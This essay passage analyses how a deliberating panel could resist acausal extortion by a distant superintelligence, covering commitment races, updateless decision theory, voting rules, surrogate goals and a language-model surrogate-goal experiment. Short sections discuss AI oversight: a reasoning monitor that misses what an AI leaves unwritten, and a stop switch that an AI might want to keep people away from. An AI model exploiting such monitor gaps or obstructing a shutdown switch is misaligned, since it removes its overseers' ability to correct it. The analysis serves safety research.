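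In the earlier example, there was about a 64% chance that someone on the fifty-member panel would raise the subject. If the unprepared panel would then give in with probability 0.3, the overall probability that it complies is about 0.19. With a prize of 100, X profits on average if that probability is above 0.1, so it can expect to gain about 10 by threatening a panel that has agreed never to think about the subject. To make the threat unprofitable, the panel would have to keep the chance of the subject coming up below about 33%, or below about 0.4% if the prize were 10,000.

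## Should deliberators commit to a policy before or after they study distant agents?

A panel that can't be sure of avoiding the subject needs a policy, and it must decide when to adopt one. If it adopts one before studying distant agents, it will be making rules about things it barely understands. It might define extortion so broadly that it turns down a fair trade with Z, the agent simulating a billion happy people. If it studies them first, the members who choose the policy may already believe that X will torment somebody unless they choose the policy X wants.

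X doesn't have to wait for the panel to finish studying distant agents, because it can already gain from threatening a panel that it expects to keep an open mind. This seems to favour committing early, but the same reasoning could lead X to commit early too.

### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others.

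His simplest example is the game of chicken, in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| First driver goes straight | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let *r* be the probability the first driver assigns to the second having already thrown out the wheel. If she throws out her own, she crashes and loses 10 with probability *r*, and otherwise wins and loses nothing, so her expected payoff is −10*r*. If she waits, she loses 1 if the other driver has committed. If the other driver hasn't, suppose that both swerve and she loses 0.5. The expected payoff of waiting is then −0.5 − 0.5*r*, so committing is better if *r* is below about 5%. If each driver puts *r* below that because she thinks the other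 is too slow to have committed, both will throw out their wheels and lose 10, when they would have lost only 0.5 each if both had waited.

Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if it binds itself before it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. X and the panel can therefore race even though no signal will ever pass between them. They crash if X commits to punishing refusal regardless of the panel's policy and the panel commits to refusing regardless of X's policy. In the earlier example, the panel values that outcome at −200.

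Well-intentioned commitments can still lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

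The disagreement behind such a war could be small. Suppose the AIs are dividing some galaxies, and the first values its share in proportion to its size, while the second values its share in proportion to the square root of its size. The first AI would get 66.7% under the Nash solution, and the second would get 38.2% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If each insists on that share, their demands add up to 104.9% of the galaxies.

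One objection is that any agent clever enough to make such commitments would foresee the disaster they could cause. Kokotajlo replies that the race to commit first may push an AI to commit before it is wise enough to foresee this. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AI might be able to do it just by altering its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

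*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by committing to a policy before it simulates the other side. Within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between commitments, like the 4.9% above, from escalating into disaster.

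Parties who can observe each other could also agree to a waiting period. Under one proposed protocol, no commitment is binding until the period ends, when each party can confirm or withdraw its own based on what the others have decided. X and the panel can't do this because neither would ever see the other's provisional commitment.

### What an early commitment gives up

Under updateless decision theory, an agent keeps to the policy its earlier self would have chosen, however much it learns. Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory with Demski, argues that this apparent solution moves the problem elsewhere without solving it.

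One example is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, somebody asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to commit to paying, because the commitment is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

The bet could instead depend on the trillionth digit of pi, which you haven't calculated, with odd for heads and even for tails. You have the same reason to commit, but only while you don't know the digit. If you learn it and let it affect your decision, you lose the benefit of the bet. But you might need the digit, or the mathematics that leads to it, for something else. Soto thinks every piece of information presents this trade-off, because learning it helps an agent respond to its actual situation but also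 lets others influence the agent through its response.

For the panel, X's disposition plays the role of the digit. If X punishes every panel that refuses, whatever its policy, a panel that learns this can avoid punishment by complying. If X threatens only panels that would comply, a panel that is ready to act on such a discovery gives X a reason to threaten it. The panel has to decide whether it will act on what it finds before it knows which kind of X it faces.

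Soto argues that the panel can't both benefit from studying and avoid X's influence by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the panel has learned, X can already influence it. If it doesn't, the panel is following its old policy and has gained nothing by studying. Nobody has found a general rule for which information to ignore. Soto expects agents with different starting beliefs to draw the line in different places, and thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will end up equally updateless.

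He allows an exception. If you knew you would need the digit only for a question on a quiz show, you could commit to calculating it there, using it and then forgetting it. If you knew exactly which bet would make the digit harmful, you could commit to ignoring it for that bet alone. Agents usually can't make such commitments because they don't know what situations they will face. But a panel worried about extortion knows of one kind of situation in which it doesn't want its findings to affect its decisions, even if it can't describe that kind exactly.

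Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can safely learn whatever it likes. But he worries that the beliefs the agent uses to choose which facts may affect its actions could be badly wrong.

Another commenter proposed that agents should first look for a joint policy that both consider fair. If that failed, each should resist strongly enough to make a bully regret not having cooperated. Soto thought this might often work, but saw two difficulties. Finding a joint policy requires the agents to think about each other, which a commitment race discourages. The other agent might also decide to punish anyone whose idea of fairness was too far from its own.

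A third commenter pointed out that committing yourself helps only if others can predict you, and that anyone can be unpredictable by choosing at random. Choosing at random would help in some games, but X would still gain from threatening panels that drew lots and gave in one time in five.

### Changing a commitment when something new turns up

An early policy may be bad because the panel misjudged some probabilities or failed to think of a possibility at all. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, addresses the second kind of mistake. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then switches to the plan that is best under those revised initial probabilities, among the plans still compatible with what it has already done.

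Their example is a game of chicken with the losses used above, 10 for a crash and 1 for giving way. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy and moves before she does. If her policy is to go straight whatever happens, a normal predictor swerves and she loses nothing, but a crazy predictor goes straight anyway and they crash. If *p* is the probability that the predictor is crazy, her expected loss from always going straight is 10*p*. She loses only 1 if she gives way to a predictor who goes straight, so giving way is the better policy if *p* is above 0.1.

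Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and has committed to going straight. She then sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she decides she should have given this possibility a probability of 0.5 from the beginning, keeping her commitment is worth −5 and giving way is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore gives way.

A normal predictor can foresee this, so it goes straight in order to give Alice the idea. She then loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always follow the best plan by its revised beliefs and also be immune to this kind of exploitation. They consider a cautious variant, in which the agent returns to its old plan whenever changing it would leave it open to exploitation, but they prefer the exploitable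 version because they think the cautious one gives up too much for its safety.

The panel's version of the crazy predictor is an extorter that punishes every refusal without checking first. With the earlier values, refusing is worth more than giving in if the chance of facing one is below about 27%. Suppose the panel commits to refusing before it has thought of such extorters, and later concludes from its research that it should have put the chance at 40%. Refusing is now worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20, and giving in is worth 20. An open-minded panel gives in, so an X that does check first will find the panel worth threatening, even if X did nothing to suggest the idea of such extorters.

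According to a footnote to *Open-minded updatelessness*, this danger arises when an adversary can make the agent aware of something that changes its plan in the adversary's favour. The new plan is the best one overall, but it harms the agent in just the cases where the adversary does this. The panel could therefore treat any discovery that favours an extorter as a warning sign. A reason to hand X the galaxies would qualify, because it is exactly what X would have wanted the panel to find. The panel could still revise its policy if it discovered that Z's offer is a real trade, since that would not reward an extorter.

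Demski defended a similar approach to updateless decision theory (UDT) in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He worries that an agent that starts with very broad beliefs and never updates them may keep obeying commands from imaginary gods. Similarly, if an updateless panel fixed its policy when it thought some terrible extorter might exist, it could keep allowing for that extorter after research had ruled it out. A commenter replied that sensible starting beliefs would make such beings very improbable. That may be right, but the panel would be choosing those beliefs when it knew least.

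Soto objected that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski answered that an agent facing the same kind of decision many times can update in some cases and not in others, and so get some of the benefits of each. Soto accepted this but said that in any single decision the agent must still choose whether to update. Demski's answer therefore applies to a panel that rules on many small questions, but a panel that assigns the galaxies once and for all still faces the choice Soto described.

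### Deals that depend on not knowing

Another drawback of waiting is that some agreements are possible only while the parties are still ignorant. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers, each with a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each is therefore far better for both.

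The powers have less reason to make a deal as they learn who is ahead. At even odds, the surplus left after each side gets just enough to agree is 98% of the total. It falls to about 9% when one side has a 99% chance of winning. The stronger side stops accepting an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92%, and when it is certain to win it has no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought concludes that the parties have to make such deals early or not at all.

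Forethought also considers the dangers of early deals, above all that people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. It suggests testing whether people understand a deal, allowing deals to be voided if they were unwise when made, and capping how much of their future resources people can commit.

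The paper's argument seems to extend to a mutual promise to make no threats, which the paper doesn't consider. In the earlier figures, X expected to gain 22 by threatening a panel with no policy and punishing refusals, and the panel expected to lose 234. If these values are comparable, and each of two parties is equally likely to be the extorter or the victim, then without a promise each can expect 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 234 = −106, so both should want one. A party would refuse only if it thought its chance of being the extorter was above about 91%.

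X and the panel probably know too much already, since the panel knows it has galaxies to lose and X knows it is a superintelligence. They could each reason as though they didn't know, as updateless agents would, but Soto doubts that distant agents could all step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. X might still be unsure whether something stronger exists, which would give it some reason to want a general ban on threats. But the enforcement methods Forethought discusses, such as inspections, gradual growth with retaliation for cheating, and a jointly built enforcer, all require contact.

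The promise would suit rival governments or AI companies on Earth much better, since they don't yet know which of them will be strongest and they could watch one another. They would also have less reason to regret it than the sale of a voucher, because giving up threats doesn't transfer any resources. But some of the best ways to enforce a deal are themselves threats. A promise to make no threats at all would rule out retaliating against whoever broke it, so the parties would have to agree on how deterrence differs from extortion.

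Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains why such a promise could matter so much. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any benefit that would make up for them. Suppose a civilization spends 98% of its resources well and 2% on carrying out threats, and each unit spent on harm does 30 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good. The result is 98 − 60 = 38, so 2% of the resources has destroyed more than half of the value. On some views that count goods and bads separately and limit how much each can matter, a future that reaches both limits has zero or negative value overall.

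Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They aren't sure that a legal system that could prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone, and they say they haven't studied the subject closely.

Their discussion is about groups that bargain with each other and might share laws and contracts. They mention acausal trade only in passing, as one of the strange questions people would have to get right. The arithmetic is the same however a victim learns of a threat, but their reasons for expecting threats come from ordinary bargaining and don't support the idea that X would bother to threaten a panel it can never meet.

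### Three schedules for one panel

The panel could fix its whole policy towards distant agents at the start and never revise it, whatever it learns later. It could study first and then choose a policy. Or it could start with one narrow rule, that it won't give a distant agent anything in order to avoid a threatened harm, and keep the power to revise that rule as it studies everything else.

Suppose, as before, that study improves the panel's decision by 5 if the panel is free to act on what it learns. Suppose also that the panel's chance of giving in is 30% with no policy and 2% under a full commitment. The narrow rule is easier to abandon than a full commitment, so assume a 5% chance under that rule. X's prize is 100, which makes a real threat worthwhile for X only if the panel's chance of giving in is above 10%.

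| Schedule | Chance of giving in | Value if X only bluffs | Value if X punishes refusals whenever threatening pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment, then study | 2% | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Study, then choose a policy | 30% | 81 | −129 |
| Narrow rule, then study | 5% | 101 | 101 |

The two committed panels get the same value in both columns because X has no reason to make real threats against them. They lose a little because their members may still frighten themselves into giving in. The narrow rule does best here, and would still beat the full commitment as long as its chance of failure was below about 8%. These figures are invented, and a panel that found it hard not to revise its rule would do better to give up the power to revise it.

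If the prize is 10,000, X profits from threatening all three panels, because the chance of compliance only has to exceed about 0.1%. The panels' expected values are about −196 for the full commitment, −129 for studying first and −184 for the narrow rule. The fully committed panel does worst because it refuses most often and X punishes each refusal. With a prize this large, an imperfect commitment can be worse than no commitment.

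The figures also exclude the trades that a full commitment would forbid, such as a fair one with Z. Under the narrow rule, the panel could study Z and decide later, as long as Z's offer would still be available.

A narrow rule is also less likely to cause a disaster between agents with different ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because they had committed to punishing bullies as well as resisting them. If they had committed only to refusing, their disagreement over 4.9% of the galaxies might have prevented a deal, but neither would have had to attack the other.

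The power to revise is the obvious target for an extorter, because a frightened panel could use it to reclassify X's demand as an offer. Given the warning sign above, the panel could apply a new definition of extortion only to demands its members did not have in mind when they changed it. They would sometimes miss a fair trade under this rule, and X might still benefit if it could predict that they would change the definition before working out what X wanted.

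## How could a deliberation process be designed to limit the exposure?

A refusal policy works only if people who may be frightened keep to a decision they made when calm. A well-designed process would depend less on their resolve. It could keep voters away from the most dangerous models, make it hard for a few frightened members to act, or leave X no reason to torment anybody.

Nobody has tested any of these designs against acausal extortion. Most of the procedural ones adapt ordinary practice in courts, laboratories and committees. The case for each depends on which of X's requirements it keeps from being met. X needs the panel to model it, infer its demand, believe its threat and decide differently as a result. X also has to predict all this well enough to expect to gain from the threat.

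### Striking threats from the reasons

The panel could publish written reasons for every verdict and refuse to accept an inferred threat as a reason. Suppose a member argues for giving up the nearby galaxies because X would otherwise torment simulated people. A reviewer would strike out that argument and ask whether the remaining ones were enough. If they weren't, the verdict would fail, so the threat would not change the panel's choice. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that an updateless agent might do something similar privately, by ignoring any evidence that makes a threat more credible, but a written rule lets someone other than the frightened person apply it.

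The rule would sometimes make the panel ignore something true and important. If X really does punish every refusal, following the rule leads to the torment. The reviewer would also have to tell threats from offers, which is hard in cases like Z's. If the rule covered only agents with no causal contact, the panel could at least consider a warning that somebody already lives in the galaxies and would fight to keep them.

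The rule is most likely to fail through pretexts. A member who is afraid of X can argue, without mentioning X, that humanity should leave the galaxies alone out of humility or so that later generations can decide, and she may come to believe it. The reviewer could check whether anyone made these arguments before the panel studied X. A better check would be to give the surviving reasons to people who have never heard of X and see whether they reach the same verdict. Neither check would work well on a simulated deliberation that outputs a program for scoring universes, because a frightened deliberator could make a small change to the program without giving a reason.

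### Modellers who cannot vote

Another design has one group study distant agents without a vote, while a second group votes without seeing the first group's models. The voters then don't know what X demands or why they should believe X would punish them, and the people who do know can't give X any galaxies.

Separating the modellers from the voters helps only to the extent that the voters think for themselves. Suppose the modellers have a 30% chance of giving in to X and recommending what it wants. If the voters follow 90% of recommendations, X still has a 27% chance of getting its way. With a prize of 100, X needs a compliance probability above 10%, so to keep it below that threshold the voters would have to follow advice given out of fear less than a third of the time. But if they rejected most of the advice they received, they would gain little from having advisers.

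The voters could ask narrow questions instead, such as whether the galaxies show signs of habitation, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unknown". Such an answer can't convey a threat. A frightened modeller could still give a false answer, and the voters would have trouble catching it without looking at the models. The panel would also miss any trade nobody thought to ask about.

### Assistants, alarms and a switch

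The panel can apply the same division to its AI assistants. An assistant that drafts minutes or estimates the cost of a space probe does not need to model alien minds, so the panel could confine such modeling to one isolated system and use weaker systems for everything else. A weak assistant may be unable to model a dangerous mind at all, which Arbital counts as protection. It would then not need an epistemic exclusion, which it might notice and remove. However, the weaker systems would give worse advice, and the isolated system would remain exposed.

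The alarm that Yudkowsky hoped for would interrupt an AI's reasoning about distant superintelligences before the AI had found a demand or a reason to believe in one. Staff would then have to decide what to do about each alarm. If one line of reasoning in 10,000 is dangerous, and the alarm catches 99% of those but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones, only about 1% of alarms would be real, and the staff might soon stop taking them seriously. Anyone who investigated properly would have to read the AI's reasoning, which could expose them to the argument. An alarm that monitors written reasoning will also miss whatever the AI doesn't write down.

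Yudkowsky's other suggestion concerns what an AI does once it holds a dangerous belief. Probable environment hacking can mislead an AI about who is sending its instructions, but not about whether a particular signal has arrived, because people who are physically present can send it directly. Yudkowsky therefore distrusted designs in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings could cause a catastrophe without such a "direct sense event" as a check. A simple version would be a switch that stops the AI regardless of who it believes pressed it, even if it is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation.

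The switch can stop a false belief from leading to an irreversible act, but only if somebody notices the problem in time. The AI must also have no motive to keep people away from the switch, which is hard to ensure when its goal is whatever a hypothetical deliberation would conclude. Whoever controls the switch gains power over everything the AI does. If X has frightened that person, they could use the switch to serve X, for example by stopping an AI that was about to settle the galaxies. The switch also doesn't help when a human panel fully understands its situation and decides to give in.

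### Twenty members and one shared argument

Voting rules are the easiest safeguard to put numbers on. As an invented example, take a panel of twenty in which each member has an independent 5% chance of yielding to X. If any member can hand over the galaxies alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it takes a majority of eleven, the chance is

Σ (from *j* = 11 to 20) C(20, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(20 − *j*) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

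where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of twenty. That is less than one in a billion.

Now suppose that the members all read the same analysis from the same AI assistant, so they don't yield independently, and that the analysis has a 5% chance of persuading all of them.

| | Members yield independently | One argument or assistant sways everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can comply for the panel | 64% | 5% |
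| Eleven members must agree to comply | Below 0.0000001% | 5% |

In the earlier model, X profits from real threats only if the chance of compliance is above 10% for a prize of 100, or about 0.11% for a prize of 10,000. If members yield independently, a panel that lets anyone act alone is worth threatening for either prize, while a panel that requires a majority is far below both thresholds. If the majority panel's members share an assistant, its chance of complying is 5%, which is still safe for a prize of 100 but about 45 times too high for a prize of 10,000. Adding members or requiring more votes wouldn't help, because the 5% doesn't depend on how the panel counts votes.

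Deliberators are more likely to share a vulnerability to acausal extortion than to be vulnerable independently of one another. The extortion works through an argument, and an argument that convinces one careful person will often convince others with the same training and evidence.

A high voting threshold can also backfire, because it protects the panel only if complying requires the panel to approve something. X wants humanity to leave the galaxies alone. If settling them required a unanimous vote, one frightened member could give X what it wanted by voting no, and the chance of compliance would return to 64%. If settling them required fifteen votes, it would take six frightened members to block it, and the chance of that is only about 0.03% if members yield independently. The panel therefore has to check whether failing to agree would give X what it wants.

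*Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses whether a target might benefit from splitting into several agents. If a threatener tries to extort ten people at once, each may refuse in the hope that the others will give in. Giving in is also less attractive if the threatener might punish everyone for one person's refusal. The paper leaves open whether splitting helps overall. Targets who don't coordinate may be easier to threaten one at a time, and it suggests ransomware as a possible example.

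Members of a panel have a similar reason to refuse, since a single vote to comply achieves nothing. But X might threaten to punish each member for her own vote rather than for the result. A member who expected the motion to fail could then vote for it to protect herself, believing that this wouldn't harm humanity. If eleven members reasoned this way, the motion would pass. A secret ballot wouldn't prevent this, because X predicts the votes rather than seeing them.

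The panel could also have less to give. One preparation in *Factors of extortion scenarios* is to hold resources that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, rather than flexible ones such as money. Similarly, a hundred panels could each decide a share of the galaxies worth 100 to X, instead of one panel deciding the whole 10,000. The threshold for each would then be 10%, assuming that X must predict and punish each panel separately. But if all hundred use the same assistant and reason alike, one prediction and one threat may cover them all.

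### Waiting and asking again

Before taking any irreversible step that would benefit a distant agent, the panel could hold two votes a few years apart and act only if both approved it. The delay would give people time to calm down after a fright and critics time to find mistakes. It would also defeat a demand for immediate action, like the one in Arbital's example of the AI and the paperclip maximizer.

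Waiting does not by itself deter X, because X cares only about the panel's final decision. Waiting also gives the panel more time to abandon its safeguards. At the earlier rate of 0.1% a year, the risk would pass the threshold for a prize of 10,000 in little more than a year. A second vote helps if most fears fade, but not if the members spend the time between votes studying X and become more convinced.

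Using separate panels might be better than having the same panel decide twice. Suppose each panel has a 5% chance of complying, and X gets the galaxies only if all of them comply. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.25% with two panels and about 0.01% with three, which is low enough even for a prize of 10,000. But suppose that one percentage point of each panel's 5% comes from an argument that would persuade any group that found it. Three panels then have about a 1% chance of all complying, and adding more panels can't bring it below 1%.

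The panels would therefore need to differ in ways that matter. They could use assistants from different developers, study the questions in different orders and keep their findings from each other. One panel could work without AI. Even so, the assistants probably learned from much of the same text, and the panels would all share one civilization and intellectual history.

Repetition also makes good decisions harder. If each panel has an 80% chance of recognizing that Z's offer is a fair trade, three independent panels would all recognize it only about 51% of the time.

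### Giving the extorter something harmless to threaten

The measures so far are meant to make threats fail. Surrogate goals are instead meant to make threats harmless, on the assumption that some will be made. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

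Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. So she changes her goals to also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. She may still pay him, however, because surrogate goals don't prevent extorters from gaining resources.

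Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize a more general version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes how a game is played so that every player is certain to do at least as well as before, even if nobody can predict how the game will go. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil, and each delegates the decision to a commission. By default, both commissions raise armies, and the countries go to war if both demand the desert. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between leaders as a war. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

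| Who demands the desert | Payoff with armies | Payoff the commissions act on | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer hurts anybody. If each commission would have demanded the desert with a probability of one in four, which is an equilibrium of this game, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The improvement doesn't depend on that probability. However, each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one. Otherwise, a country that secretly sent its army would get 5 and the other −5.

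A surrogate goal could, in theory, help the panel a lot. Suppose X punished refusals by making harmless spheres, and lost as much by doing so as by carrying out the original punishment. In the earlier figures, the panel with no policy could then expect 76 instead of −134, just as if X were bluffing, and X's expected gain would stay at 22. The fully committed panel facing a prize of 10,000 would go from about −196 to 98, because X's punishments would no longer hurt anyone. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before taking measures that hurt extorters, such as a refusal policy, so that any punishment for those measures also targets the surrogate goal.

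### Can this work without communication?

X has to know about the surrogate goal, which is usually a problem. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that people learn what others care about mainly by watching what they do, but an agent with a good surrogate goal does almost nothing about it in ordinary life. This difficulty largely disappears here because X never watches the panel, and an X that can predict the panel well enough to threaten it could probably predict its surrogate goal too. But an X that knew only what panels in general are like would have no reason to think of platinum spheres. Baumann thinks that agents who can't communicate might have to choose surrogates that stand out to everyone, but nobody knows what would stand out to X.

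The panel also has to work out which threat X has chosen. If tormenting people and making spheres require the same resources and work equally well, X has no reason to prefer the spheres. The panel could make itself slightly more likely to give in to the harmless threat, and X would then choose it. How much more likely it needs to be depends on what resources each would take, which the panel can only guess. X will still threaten torment if the increase is too small, and a larger increase than necessary makes the panel a better target.

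The panel's members might also refuse more often if they know that refusal has become harmless, in which case X would do better to threaten torment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives a general condition for safe Pareto improvements, which is that each party must be confident that the other won't bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful. In the best-developed theory, each party checks exactly what the other would have done in different circumstances. The Center asks whether surrogate goals could require less, since it might be enough to verify that an AI's goals had changed.

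A surrogate goal requires only one side to change, so it might work between agents who never meet. An agreement like the one between Aliceland and Bobbesia would be much harder for them, because the commissions can see each other's instructions and these agents cannot. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) relies on players being able to detect broken promises by observing the game. X and the panel could not detect a broken promise, and would have to reason their way to the same agreement independently.

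People probably can't give themselves a surrogate goal such as dreading platinum spheres. Baumann speculates that a whole society might instil an arbitrary goal in its next generation, and that strong feelings about flag burning may already work a little like this. Designers could more easily give a surrogate goal to an AI assistant or a simulated deliberator, but this has the same drawback as building in pride, because the deliberation would begin with a made-up value. A dormant version, in which the deliberator objects only to spheres made to carry out a threat, would distort the verdict less. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again, since it would now really care about the spheres. Baumann thinks the agent could also value keeping its new goals, but deliberators who are supposed to question all their values would probably question that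 one too.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, reports what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wanted agents built on language models to respond to threats to burn money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tried several methods on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Simply instructing the model worked badly. Training it on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, the model rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

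The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, it changed the agents' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. However, every threat scenario described the threat to the agent. The experiment shows that some AI agents can treat two stated threats alike, but not that they would do so with a threat they had to infer, or that an extorter would choose the harmless threat.

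A human panel could copy the three steps. A clerk would take any inferred threat to make spheres and rewrite it as a threat to torment people, and the members would vote on each threat without knowing whether it had been rewritten. They wouldn't need to dread spheres, but they would know about the clerk, and might refuse more readily because they suspected that the threat was harmless.

### Who may read the reasoning?

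Safeguards that limit who learns what also make a panel's work harder to check. If a panel gave away a galaxy and refused to explain why, the public couldn't tell whether it had made a wise trade, given in to a threat or lied. Publishing the full reasoning would let outsiders check, but it would also give everyone the detailed models the panel had tried to confine to a few people.

Publication would be dangerous mainly if it reached people with power over the verdict. An electorate that can replace the panel, or a legislature that can overrule it, indirectly controls what happens to the galaxies. If either learns the argument and demands that the panel comply, separating the modellers from the panel members who vote will have achieved very little.

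Secrecy can itself make compliance more likely, because it excludes outside critics, who are among the people most likely to notice that one bad argument has persuaded the whole panel. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel has a 5% chance of a shared error that leads it to comply, and that publication would let critics catch half of these errors but add a 3% chance that a frightened public forces the panel to comply. The chance of compliance would then be about 5.4% with publication, compared with 5% under secrecy. If critics caught four out of five errors, the chance with publication would be about 4%, and publication would be safer.

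The panel could try to get most of both benefits by publishing selectively. It could publish its rules, its votes, its general arguments about distant agents and the fact that a reviewer had struck out a threat. It would withhold only detailed models of particular agents, which a few outside auditors could read. The general argument has been public since 2010, so hiding it would achieve little. The auditors should use their own AI assistants, or they may share the panel's errors. They should be able to report mistakes but not change the verdict, since an auditor with a veto would be another target for extortion.

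This still requires the public to trust the auditors. A faction that wanted to hide something embarrassing could call it a dangerous model, and nobody outside could contradict it. An independent judge could decide what to withhold, but would have to read the material first. The panel could set a date for publishing everything, but the models may be just as dangerous on that date unless the decision can no longer be changed by then. In that case, criticism would come too late to save the galaxies.
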